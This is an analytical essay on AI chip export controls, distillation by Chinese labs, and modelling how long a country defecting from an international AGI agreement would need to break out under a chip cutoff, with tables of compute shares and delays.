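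Anthropic's *2028* (2026) alleges that Chinese companies do this on a large scale, through thousands of fraudulent accounts that evade its limits on access. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use distillation to avoid building their own training data. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and wants the government to restrict the practice, so it is not a neutral source. OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints, but they have the same interest.

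Moonshot answers that the improvement in Kimi K3 came mainly from its own changes to the model's design, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. The following months were something like an experiment. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and for more than two months no Chinese company released a model that attracted much notice. Some commentators took the lull as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. Then, in late October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives a comparison from another Artificial Analysis index, in which the model came second to Claude Opus 5.5.

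K3.1 Pro is a less clear counterexample than 佘 suggests, because Moonshot could have trained it on answers collected before the defences went up, or on answers from K3 itself. But the new defences did not stop Chinese progress within a few months.

K3's uneven results are consistent with some distillation, which means training on another model's answers. thezvi calls it "somewhat distilled" and thinks it is closer to the frontier in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions, than in pretraining, the huge first stage on text. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain its poor cyber results. A distilled model would be best at whatever its developers thought to ask the other model about. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves.

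### The case of DeepSeek

People who think the controls failed often cite DeepSeek, as do some who think they worked. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. That December DeepSeek released V3, and the model's technical report describes training it on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slowed links. Those chips have about a fortieth of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger campus.

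DeepSeek engineered V3 to cope with the shortage. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece of text, so each step takes far less arithmetic than its size suggests. DeepSeek did much of that arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It also set aside part of each chip to manage traffic over the slow links, and scheduled the work so the chips kept calculating while they waited for data. The report's famous $5.6 million cost covers the chip time for the final run, but not the research and failed experiments before it.

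R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, came out in January 2025. Raschka finds that it was 130 days behind the best closed models at release. After that, DeepSeek stopped catching up. By Epoch AI's estimates, the updated R1 of May 2025 took 4.0 × 10^24 operations to train, and V3.2, half a year later, took only 5% more. DeepSeek's score rose by about four points in that time, which is a lot for so little extra compute. But the updated R1 had been five points behind OpenAI's o3, and V3.2 was seven points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so this is only weak evidence that the gap grew. DeepSeek itself writes in its V3.2 paper that the model knows less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

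DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's Ascend chips also shows how much it depended on Nvidia. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to train R1's successor on Ascends. DeepSeek could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Ascends for inference. The same arrangement would help a defector, because using Ascends for inference frees better chips for training.

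The next big model, V4 Pro, is the one CAISI placed eight months behind in April 2026. According to Anthropic, American officials and the press say DeepSeek trained its latest model on Nvidia chips banned from sale to China. If so, V4 is poor evidence that a company can manage without them.

### Did the controls work?

CSIS and Anthropic both hold that compute decides who leads, but they expect the controls to show results at different times. CSIS expects the controls to hurt only when a single model takes millions of chips, so it would predict a small gap today. A drawback is that no result before about 2030 could count against this argument.

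Anthropic thinks compute is already the constraint and that leaks hide its effect. Its best evidence comes from executives at leading Chinese AI companies, who name the chip shortage as a main obstacle. One at a large cloud company said the effect of supplying American chips would be "huge, really huge". These executives want chips and have reason to exaggerate, but they are more credible because they were contradicting China's official position that the controls are futile.

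Anthropic argues that the American lead could grow to 12 to 24 months if governments shut down smuggling, offshore renting and distillation. It cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The formula above gives a lag of 14 months for that ratio, so the lower half of Anthropic's range is plausible without further assumptions. The upper half would also require China's algorithms to fall behind.

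The opposing case has two versions. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, makes the first, arguing that the controls backfire by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Its main example is Huawei. According to ITIF, the first Ascend chip Huawei had made in mainland China was slightly better than the one TSMC had made. ITIF also points to a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) that the Chinese government set up in 2024.

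ITIF's own figures weaken the causal claim. The Chinese government had put 139 billion yuan into a similar fund in 2014 and 204 billion into another in 2019, so it was paying for self-sufficiency long before the AI chip controls of 2022. ITIF also describes the banned H20 as comparable to the H100, but the two are comparable in memory, not in computing speed. ITIF does support some controls, and wants allies to keep withholding chipmaking machines because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". It disagrees with Anthropic mainly about whether to sell China finished chips.

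Chatham House makes the other argument for why the controls fail, that software can make up for hardware. It accepts that they limit Chinese companies' compute, but points out that DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. It credits better memory management and synthetic data, which is training text written by AI models. The price advantage depends on the task. When CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Synthetic data also complicates Chatham House's argument, because if the text comes from a competitor's model, training on it is distillation.

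The two sides' underlying disagreement is about who benefits from efficiency. Anthropic replies that better algorithms multiply the value of compute rather than replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, which also need chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so an American company with ten times as many chips could adopt them too. That seems right up to a point. Efficiency closes the gap only if the follower improves faster than the leader, or if the leader's extra compute stops helping much. Chinese developers seemed to improve faster for a while, but partly by learning from the leader.

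Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. The gap has narrowed since 2022, but without them it might have closed entirely, or China might now be ahead. Comparing progress before and after the controls can't isolate their effect, because ChatGPT came out the month after the first AI chip controls and set off a worldwide rush of investment. Comparisons with developers outside China are also imperfect. Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chips are therefore not enough to keep a company at the frontier, but this doesn't show how Moonshot, Kimi's developer, would have done with Amazon's supply.

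The American rule of November 2026 on rented computing might offer a better test, since it could take away a large part of China's compute at a known date, but its expected effect is small enough that it would be hard to detect. If Chinese developers lost all their rented chips, which ChinaTalk estimates at 37% of their compute, their lag would grow by just under three months according to the formula. The measured lag can move by a month between one release and the next, and the different measures disagree by more than three months.

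The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months without coming close to stopping them. They were also never a cutoff, because for years at a time they left open most of the routes that partners in an AGI agreement would try to close on the first day.

### Following a leader and getting there first

Chinese companies have shown that a country with far fewer chips can stay a few months behind the leaders, but not that it can lead. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A defector trying to reach AGI first would at some point have no better model to distil and no published method to borrow, so it would have to run its own experiments, including the ones that fail. Anthropic's argument that discovery takes compute is stronger for that stage than for the past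 four years of Chinese AI, so a cutoff could then hurt more than the Chinese record suggests.

But a country that defected from a joint project would already have done most of its copying. Its researchers would know the project's methods, including the approaches that failed, and might take the latest weights with them. It would start level with its partners, rather than several months behind as Chinese developers have, and might need little further progress to reach AGI. Blocking distillation would achieve little against a country that already had the model.

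The effect of a chip cutoff also depends on what the partners do. If they keep developing AI at full speed, a defector that started level with them and got no new chips would be about five and a half months behind after a year, and the partners would probably build AGI first. They would have to stop selling the defector access to their newer models, or it could go back to copying them. If the agreement instead caps everyone's capabilities, the partners stop advancing. The defector is then ahead of them from its first improvement, however few chips it has, so measuring its lag in months behind the leader no longer makes sense.

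The partners would also know less about the defector's progress than outsiders now know about China's. Outsiders can measure the Chinese lag because Chinese companies publish their models and anyone can test them. A government racing for AGI would have strong reason to stop publication. CSIS thinks the United States might not learn of a major Chinese advance until one to two years after it happened, which could be longer than the whole breakout.

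## How long a breakaway project would need

How long a breakout takes depends on how much work the defector has left and how fast it can do that work alone. Relevant forecasts range from about a year to well over a decade, partly because forecasters use different end points.

### Where a breakout ends

The nearest end point is automated AI research, which the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, divides into steps. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a harder target. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would do better with AI researchers and no humans than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

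AGI requires more than skill at AI research. Lifland and colleagues forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). TED-AI is a stricter standard than AGI because it must beat the best human experts at virtually every task.

The last end point is a decisive advantage, meaning enough power that other countries can no longer resist or catch up. A state might need to build new weapons or factories for that, as well as the AI that designs them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between the date when someone builds a system, the date when it changes the physical world, and the date after which human decisions no longer matter.

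Partners in an AGI agreement would be wise to ensure that chip cutoffs and sanctions take effect before a defector can automate AI research. Automated research need not be dangerous in itself, but a defector that achieved it would no longer depend on scarce human researchers and might build AGI within months.

### What the defector has to work with

Researchers think of ways to improve AI and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

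speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a defector leaves with half of the joint project's research labour, counting work by both people and AI, and has the same amount of compute as the joint project had, it makes software progress at 68% of the joint project's speed. With all the labour and half the compute, it progresses at 73% of that speed, and with half of each, at exactly 50%.

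AI can replace some of the missing staff, and running it may take few chips. Dean expected the leading company to have 15 to 20 million H100e at the end of 2027, and to need only 6% of them to run a million superintelligent researchers at 50 times human thinking speed. A country with 3 million H100e could run 150,000 to 200,000 such researchers on the same share of its chips, though probably fewer in practice, because Dean assumed chips specialised for inference. He allotted 35% of the company's compute to research experiments, so a shortage of chips would probably limit a defector's experiments before it limited its supply of AI researchers.

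The defector's starting capability matters most because it determines how much work remains. A defector could start close to AGI without having joined a project. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains an SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights.

### A growth model for AI software

Economists use a simple equation for how research improves technology, and AI forecasters have borrowed it:

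dA/dt = k A^(1−β) R^λ

A is the level of AI software, meaning how much a given set of chips can do with the best known algorithms. dA/dt is how fast A rises. R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. Doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With constant effort, the percentage growth rate of A falls by a factor of 2^β each time A doubles.

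The ratio r = λ/β shows which effect is stronger. When λ is 1, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort spent on it.

Suppose that AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then provides more AI researchers, or smarter ones, so R rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without new chips, which is a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows even though the research force keeps growing.

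Take λ = 1 and a first doubling that lasts three months:

| r | First five doublings | Next five | All ten | Tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 22 months | 52 months | 74 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 15 months | 15 months | 30 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 7 months | 19 months | 1 month |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. At the threefold yearly improvement Scher and colleagues cite, that would take a little over six years. At r = 1.2 the defector makes the same progress in 19 months, but at r = 0.8 it is barely faster than the ordinary pace. These times are proportional to the length of the first doubling, so if that takes six months, every time in the table doubles.

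The middle columns matter for designing an agreement because they show how long a member that leaves a joint project partway would need to finish alone. At r = 1.2, all ten doublings take 19 months. A joint project that stops after five doublings has used 12 of those months, so a member that leaves at that point would need only seven more. At r = 0.8, the same member would need more than four years.

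The equation fails if extrapolated far enough. At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 27 months, which is impossible. Real software must approach some limit, and r must fall as software nears it.

### How large r is

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has done the best-known work on r. It estimated r by comparing past growth in research effort with the improvement in software that followed. Its central estimate is about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take eight months at r = 3.6, while at r = 0.4 the tenth doubling alone takes almost 3,000 years.

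Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) combined this range with guesses about how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. It held compute fixed, which makes the result unusually relevant to a cutoff. It estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in that time.

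The guess about limits came from asking researchers in interviews how much more efficient than the human brain software could become. One of the paper's authors later agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty is much wider than the paper allowed, which would make very dramatic explosions more probable. That affects the end of the process more than the beginning, which is mostly what matters to partners racing to stop a breakout.

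*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, argues that besides improving software, AI could speed up its own progress by designing better chips and helping to build more chip factories. A cutoff would largely block both of these hardware routes in a country without its own advanced chip industry, but it would not directly affect AI's ability to improve its own software.

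### Would a fixed stock of chips stop it?

The example above assumes that research effort grows as fast as software improves. That is doubtful if experiments need chips and the supply of chips is fixed. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling AI labour while compute stays constant raises research effort by only 46%. If r is 1.2 when both inputs grow, ten doublings would take 85 months with fixed compute instead of 19. This calculation may exaggerate the delay, because an estimate of r from real research already partly reflects scarce chips.

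Better software can also reduce the number of chips each experiment needs. If a test that needed 1,000 chips needs only 500 after software efficiency has doubled, the same stock of chips can run twice as many tests, and the defector again needs 19 months. But this works only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability. If they have to test new methods on models as big as the latest ones, each test needs as many chips as before.

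Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute. The two looked like good substitutes when the paper measured research compute alone, but like complements when it measured how many experiments at the scale of the latest models that compute would allow. If they are complements, more of one is of little use without more of the other. Data from four companies over a decade can't settle which measure is right.

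If labour and compute are complements, fixed chips put a ceiling on speed however many AI researchers there are. A standard formula for combining two equally important inputs is

speed = (½ labour^ρ + ½ compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a more negative ρ (rho) makes it harder to replace one with the other. With unlimited labour and fixed compute, research can go at most 32 times as fast if ρ is −0.2, about 6 times if it is −0.4 and only twice as fast if it is −1. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts the low ceilings. Economists mostly estimated ρ from ordinary workers and machines, and an abundance of very capable researchers could choose better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the bad ones early.

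The dispute matters less when the defector is closer to finishing. Three doublings take 8 months in the optimistic case and 11 in Greenblatt's version with fixed chips. Scarce chips would do little to stop a defector that needs only three more doublings, though they would do a lot to stop one that still needs ten.

### What happened at Anthropic

Until recently, all of this was speculation about future systems. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined data on released and unreleased models, compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

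In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

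If AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as before, the labs' research labour may have grown by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training compute and software, so if compute grew at its usual rate, software must have improved two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas have also been becoming harder to find at a faster rate, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 12 times.

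Tadepalli at first accepted this account but later changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that a company whose researchers became more productive would be foolish not to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. If Anthropic's experimental compute grew to twice its trend level, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

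He also thinks the staff polls can't be right, because even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's compute, to keep the latest models instead of an older one. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

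His argument about trade-offs is more convincing than an emoji poll, though researchers may be poor judges of both questions. If he is right, a cutoff would slow a breakaway project more than METR's 80% suggests. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If its research compute grows as fast, Greenblatt's formula implies that the new chips alone would make software research almost 1.9 times as fast by the end of a year. A breakaway project that received no new chips would not get this speedup.

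Google DeepMind's recovery is further evidence, in Tadepalli's view, that AI's help with research does not yet decide who leads. He had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to stay ahead of the company with the help of better internal models. Google DeepMind's newest public models then roughly matched theirs, although its own results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. Tadepalli acknowledges that the company is probably still behind on unreleased models.

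### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's findings surprised even forecasters who expected fast progress. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave even odds of an SAR before 2029. In November Lifland and colleagues all forecast that one would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They tried several methods:

| Method | Predicted date of an SAR |
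|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July to December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Run their full model, keeping only runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

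These methods give fairly similar results, but nearly all of them use the same few months of data from one company. The full model had also assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up as large as the one METR reported, and Lifland and colleagues had not worked out why it was wrong.

They put the chance of TED-AI (AI that dominates every field) before 2028 at 35% to 65%, so they expect it to follow automated AI research by only months. The group's earlier estimates were slower. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. At those rates, that year would stretch to between 16 and 18 months.

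Tadepalli objects in particular to the step from an SAR to TED-AI. METR studied AI research, where a computer can score many of the results, and AI that excels there may still lack data about law, medicine or war. METR's work is therefore not evidence against the view that progress will stall between those two stages. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, is closer to the AI Futures Project's view, but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under half.

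Expert surveys and trends in AI capabilities point to later dates for AGI, between about 2030 and 2040, though it could come sooner. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the public and superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to lean towards the earlier dates, though they don't show that the earliest ones are right.

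| From | To | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frontier in November 2026 | SAR | 3 to 20 months | Lifland and colleagues |
| The frontier in November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance within 14 months | Lifland and colleagues |
| Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | 16 to 18 months | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| Full automation of AI research | Three years of ordinary progress later | 60% chance within 12 months | Forethought |

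None of these estimates is quite a breakout time. Except for Forethought's, they describe companies that keep buying chips, so a defector under a chip cutoff would need longer from the same starting point. But the defector could start well ahead of any public model, which would shorten the time.

A decisive advantage could take much longer to achieve than any of these technical milestones, because a government probably can't rebuild an army or an economy around AI in a few months. This delay would protect partners less against cyberattacks, because attackers can check whether an attack worked and don't need anyone's cooperation. A government that has broken an AGI agreement would also put AI to use faster than a hospital or a bank does.

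### A covert project

A defector might prefer to build AGI in secret. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, explores this possibility in a plan for an agreement between the US and China. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement, but the two governments delay it until 2040, which gives a hidden project years to catch up.

In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of the world's chips are used for AI research, so the covert project has about one two-hundredth as many as legal AI research does. A member of the team separately estimated that China, if it acted competently, could hide a median of about 0.5% of the world's compute, which would be a million H100e at that date.

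How much the covert project can do with so few chips depends on λ. If AI does all the research and λ is 1, the project moves at one two-hundredth of the speed the legal projects could reach with all their chips, so in ten years it does 18 days of their work. If λ is 0.5, a small team wastes much less effort than a huge one, so the project moves at one-fourteenth of that speed and does eight and a half months of their work in ten years. Neither figure includes the acceleration from the project's own improving AI.

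They also leave out what the project can learn from others. If the legal projects publish nearly all their methods, as the plan prefers, one of its authors estimates that a covert project could use about 38% of their progress. Much stricter secrecy would cut that to 7%, but it would also hide the work from regulators and outside researchers. Under the plan, the legal projects therefore advance mainly by adding chips, which inspectors can count and guard, rather than by improving algorithms, which leak.

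*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, expresses confidence that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace, since about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments can declare. Another member of the team is less sure, and puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the legal ones, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20%. A project with so few chips could catch up because the legal projects are deliberately holding back.

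### Why open defection is faster

A country that defects openly can use every chip it has. If China still had a tenth of the world's compute in 2029, it would have 20 million H100e, 40 times as many as the covert project. A first doubling that took the open project three months would take the covert project ten years if λ is 1, or 19 months if λ is 0.5.

An open defector also avoids the other constraints of secrecy. It can put its chips into a few large sites with the power they need, run training on a scale that nobody could conceal, and recruit any researcher in the country. Dean expected China to combine its compute into one national effort even without an agreement to break. But an open defector gives up the time a covert project would have before anyone noticed, which might stretch to years.

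The plan rates the collapse of the deal as more likely than a successful secret project. One author estimates a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years. To limit the damage if that happened, the scenario has new data centres built where they could be destroyed. Without such a precaution, a state that openly broke the deal would start with its share of the existing chips, a stock that makes the covert project look small. In 2029 China's share, one tenth, would alone equal all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

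## Comparing the cutoff lag with the breakout time

To turn forecasts for companies that keep buying chips into breakout times, one can ask how long the defector would have taken if deliveries had continued, and then work out how much longer it takes without them. Take four imaginary defectors:

- **A small importer** has 100,000 H100e and no chip factories. With deliveries, it would have reached AGI in three years.
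- **A large importer** has 3 million H100e and no chip factories. It would have needed nine months.
- **A chipmaker** also has 3 million H100e, roughly China's stock, and its factories add 500,000 a year, about what Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese memory alone. It would have needed two years.
- **The leader** has 40 million H100e, roughly what the United States will have at the start of 2027 if recent growth continues. It would have needed one year. It designs its own chips, so its partners can withhold only fabrication, memory or chipmaking machines.

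All four cases use invented times to AGI and assume that the chip stock would have grown 2.5-fold a year without a cutoff, every chip is used for the project, nobody smuggles chips and no chip wears out. The partners act on the day of the breakaway, but the defector has three months' worth of chips that it has bought and not yet switched on. The leader also receives chips already in production, which gives it about five months of normal growth after a memory ban and seven after a halt to new dies.

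The table uses the formulas from the arithmetic of a cutoff. The shorter delay applies if algorithms improve threefold a year with or without the cutoff, and the longer delay applies if they do not improve at all.

| Defector | Share of expected compute after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Delay to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small importer | 80% | 50% | 20% | 21 months to 10 years |
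| Large importer | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Chipmaker | 82% | 55% | 25% | 9 to 21 months |
| Leader, without memory | 93% | 59% | 23% | About 2 months |
| Leader, without new dies | 100% | 68% | 27% | About 1 month |
| Leader, without new machines | 100% | 100% | 100% | None |

The two importers lose the same share of their compute at the same speed, but the cutoff delays the small importer by years and the large one by only weeks. The large importer's delay is this short even though the cutoff passes the timing test, leaving it with a fifth less compute than expected after six months, three months before it would have finished.

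### The small importer

After two years the small importer has 126,000 H100e instead of 625,000. But if it smuggled in 48,000 H100e a year, a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates China received in 2025, it would have 65% of its expected compute after one year, and the shorter delay would fall from 21 months to 13.

A state could also find a way to build AGI with far fewer chips, but sudden breakthroughs of this kind have been rare, according to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). This suggests that a hidden project with few chips would progress slowly. However, the team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that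 its estimates remain very uncertain.

### The large importer

Every month the partners take to notice the breakaway or argue about it gives the defector another month of normal growth. If they took three months to act against the large importer, the delay would shrink from six or seven weeks to about ten days. If they acted at once and also stopped the three months' worth of chips still waiting to be installed, the delay would rise to three or four months, which is about the most a chip cutoff could achieve against a country nine months from AGI.

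### The chipmaker

Domestic production helps the chipmaker little in the first year, because 500,000 H100e is small compared with the 4.5 million it would otherwise have gained. If its factories expanded as Huawei's are expected to, it would have 58% of its expected compute after one year and 31% after two, and the delay would be 7 to 14 months.

China would also lose the chips it rents abroad. If they made up 37% of its compute, as ChinaTalk estimated for the end of 2025, China would have 35% of its expected compute after a year. The nine-month delay would then grow to more than 13 months. This assumes the cloud companies close China's accounts on the first day.

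Chips the partners sold before the breakaway can offset much of the delay from a cutoff. Exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029, according to CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. If the chipmaker had bought that many shortly before it defected, it would finish about five months sooner after the cutoff, canceling more than half of the nine-month delay.

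### The leader

The United States depends heavily on factories it does not control. TSMC's Arizona plant now makes some American chips, but TechSpot reports that they are still sent to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Japan supplies about 90% of the world's blank silicon wafers, according to ORF's *The Global Microchip Conflict*, so even factories in the United States need foreign wafers.

If Taiwan refused to ship anything, including chips it had already made, the leader would be in the same position as an importer, with half of its expected compute after a year. This would delay a one-year project by three to four months. A memory ban would probably have less effect than the table suggests, because Micron, one of the three suppliers, is American. Refusing to sell chipmaking machines would have no effect within two years.

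Such a cutoff would also hurt the partners. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes a RAND exercise in which American officials and companies considered the loss of Taiwan's chip production after a Chinese attempt at unification. The participants found "generally no good short-term options". Taiwan's other customers would avoid that disruption if its factories kept running for them, but most of the designs those factories manufacture belong to American companies.

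### The break-even point

Suppose the partners consider a cutoff worthwhile only if it adds at least six months. If it takes effect at once and algorithms stand still, the project must need at least 1.4 stock-years, or about 17 months of work on the chips the defector already has. With deliveries, the same project would have taken 11 months. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

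| Assumption | Break-even in stock-years | Months the project would have taken with deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Stock would have grown 3-fold a year | 1.3 | 10 |
| **Stock would have grown 2.5-fold a year** | **1.4** | **11** |
| Stock would have grown 1.7-fold a year | 1.7 | 15 |
| 10% of the normal flow leaks through | 1.7 | 12 |
| Home factories add a sixth of the original stock each year | 1.7 | 12 |
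| Three months of chips await installation | 2.0 | 14 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year with deliveries, 2-fold without | 2.2 | 10 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year either way | 4.9 | 14 |
| As above, with three months of chips awaiting installation | 8.4 | 17 |

Progress in algorithms affects the break-even point most, followed by the backlog. The rate of that progress after a cutoff is also one of the hardest inputs to predict. Epoch AI can measure the stock's growth rate far better than either, but that rate makes little difference within its likely range.

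The break-even point varies more than sixfold in stock-years, but only from 10 to 17 months when measured by how long the project would have taken with deliveries, so the second measure is the more useful rule of thumb. A cutoff adds six months only if the defector was still roughly a year or more from finishing. Lifland and colleagues' estimates for a superhuman AI researcher range from 3 to 20 months from November 2026, so some are shorter than that and some are longer. A defector that left a joint project with today's best models might therefore already be too close to finishing for a cutoff to add six months.

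Pooling the country's chips could erase the gain, since Berg and Ho estimate that it gives the largest project four to five times as much compute. If the government pooled the chips on the first day, a project that would have needed 18 months at its old size would finish in about a year despite the cutoff, under the assumptions in the last row of the table. In practice, pooling would take longer than a day.

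### Chips that pile up during a pause

An agreement can itself also shorten the breakout time. Plan A, the arrangement described in *AI 2040*, holds back software from about 2030 but lets the stock of chips keep growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that if the deal collapses, the larger stock would speed up a software intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. One that would have taken a year without the extra chips would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

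A chip cutoff would hardly delay a two-week breakout. At the present growth rate, an embargo that took effect instantly would delay it by about six hours.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed time however many chips a project has. If researchers have to wait a week to see how an attempt went, more compute does not shorten the wait. This is a good reason to doubt the one-day figure, but the cutoff would still achieve little, because it would delay even a month-long breakout by only about a day.

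### Staying ahead of the defector

So a cutoff often adds little to the time a defector already close to AGI needs, but it might still matter because power is relative. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the United States' economy growing by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, America's economy would be nine times as big as China's, and America could "easily crush its rival". Chip stocks diverge much faster when one side's stops growing altogether. A coalition that started level with the defector and grew its compute 2.5-fold a year would have nine times as much as the defector in under two and a half years.

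Export policy can affect the ratio sooner than that. IFP estimates that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China that year. If it approved sales of Nvidia's B30A to China, the ratio would fall below four.

The AI Futures Project's rule gives a rough estimate of how much time such a lead provides. If a defector with a tenth of the coalition's compute needs a year to go from the joint project's models to AGI, the coalition would need about two and a half months starting from the same models. It could spend nine months negotiating and still finish first. With only three times the defector's compute, the coalition would need five and a half months, so it could wait about six months before starting.

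This seems to be the strongest reason to value a compute advantage, but most of the advantage comes from the chips each side already has. A cutoff roughly doubles the coalition's compute relative to an importer's in the first year, but the coalition may already start with ten or more times as much. Against the leader, the partners start with less compute. They could roughly match the leader after a year if TSMC kept making American-designed chips and sold them to everyone except the leader. They would also need enough data centres to run all the chips, which is doubtful.

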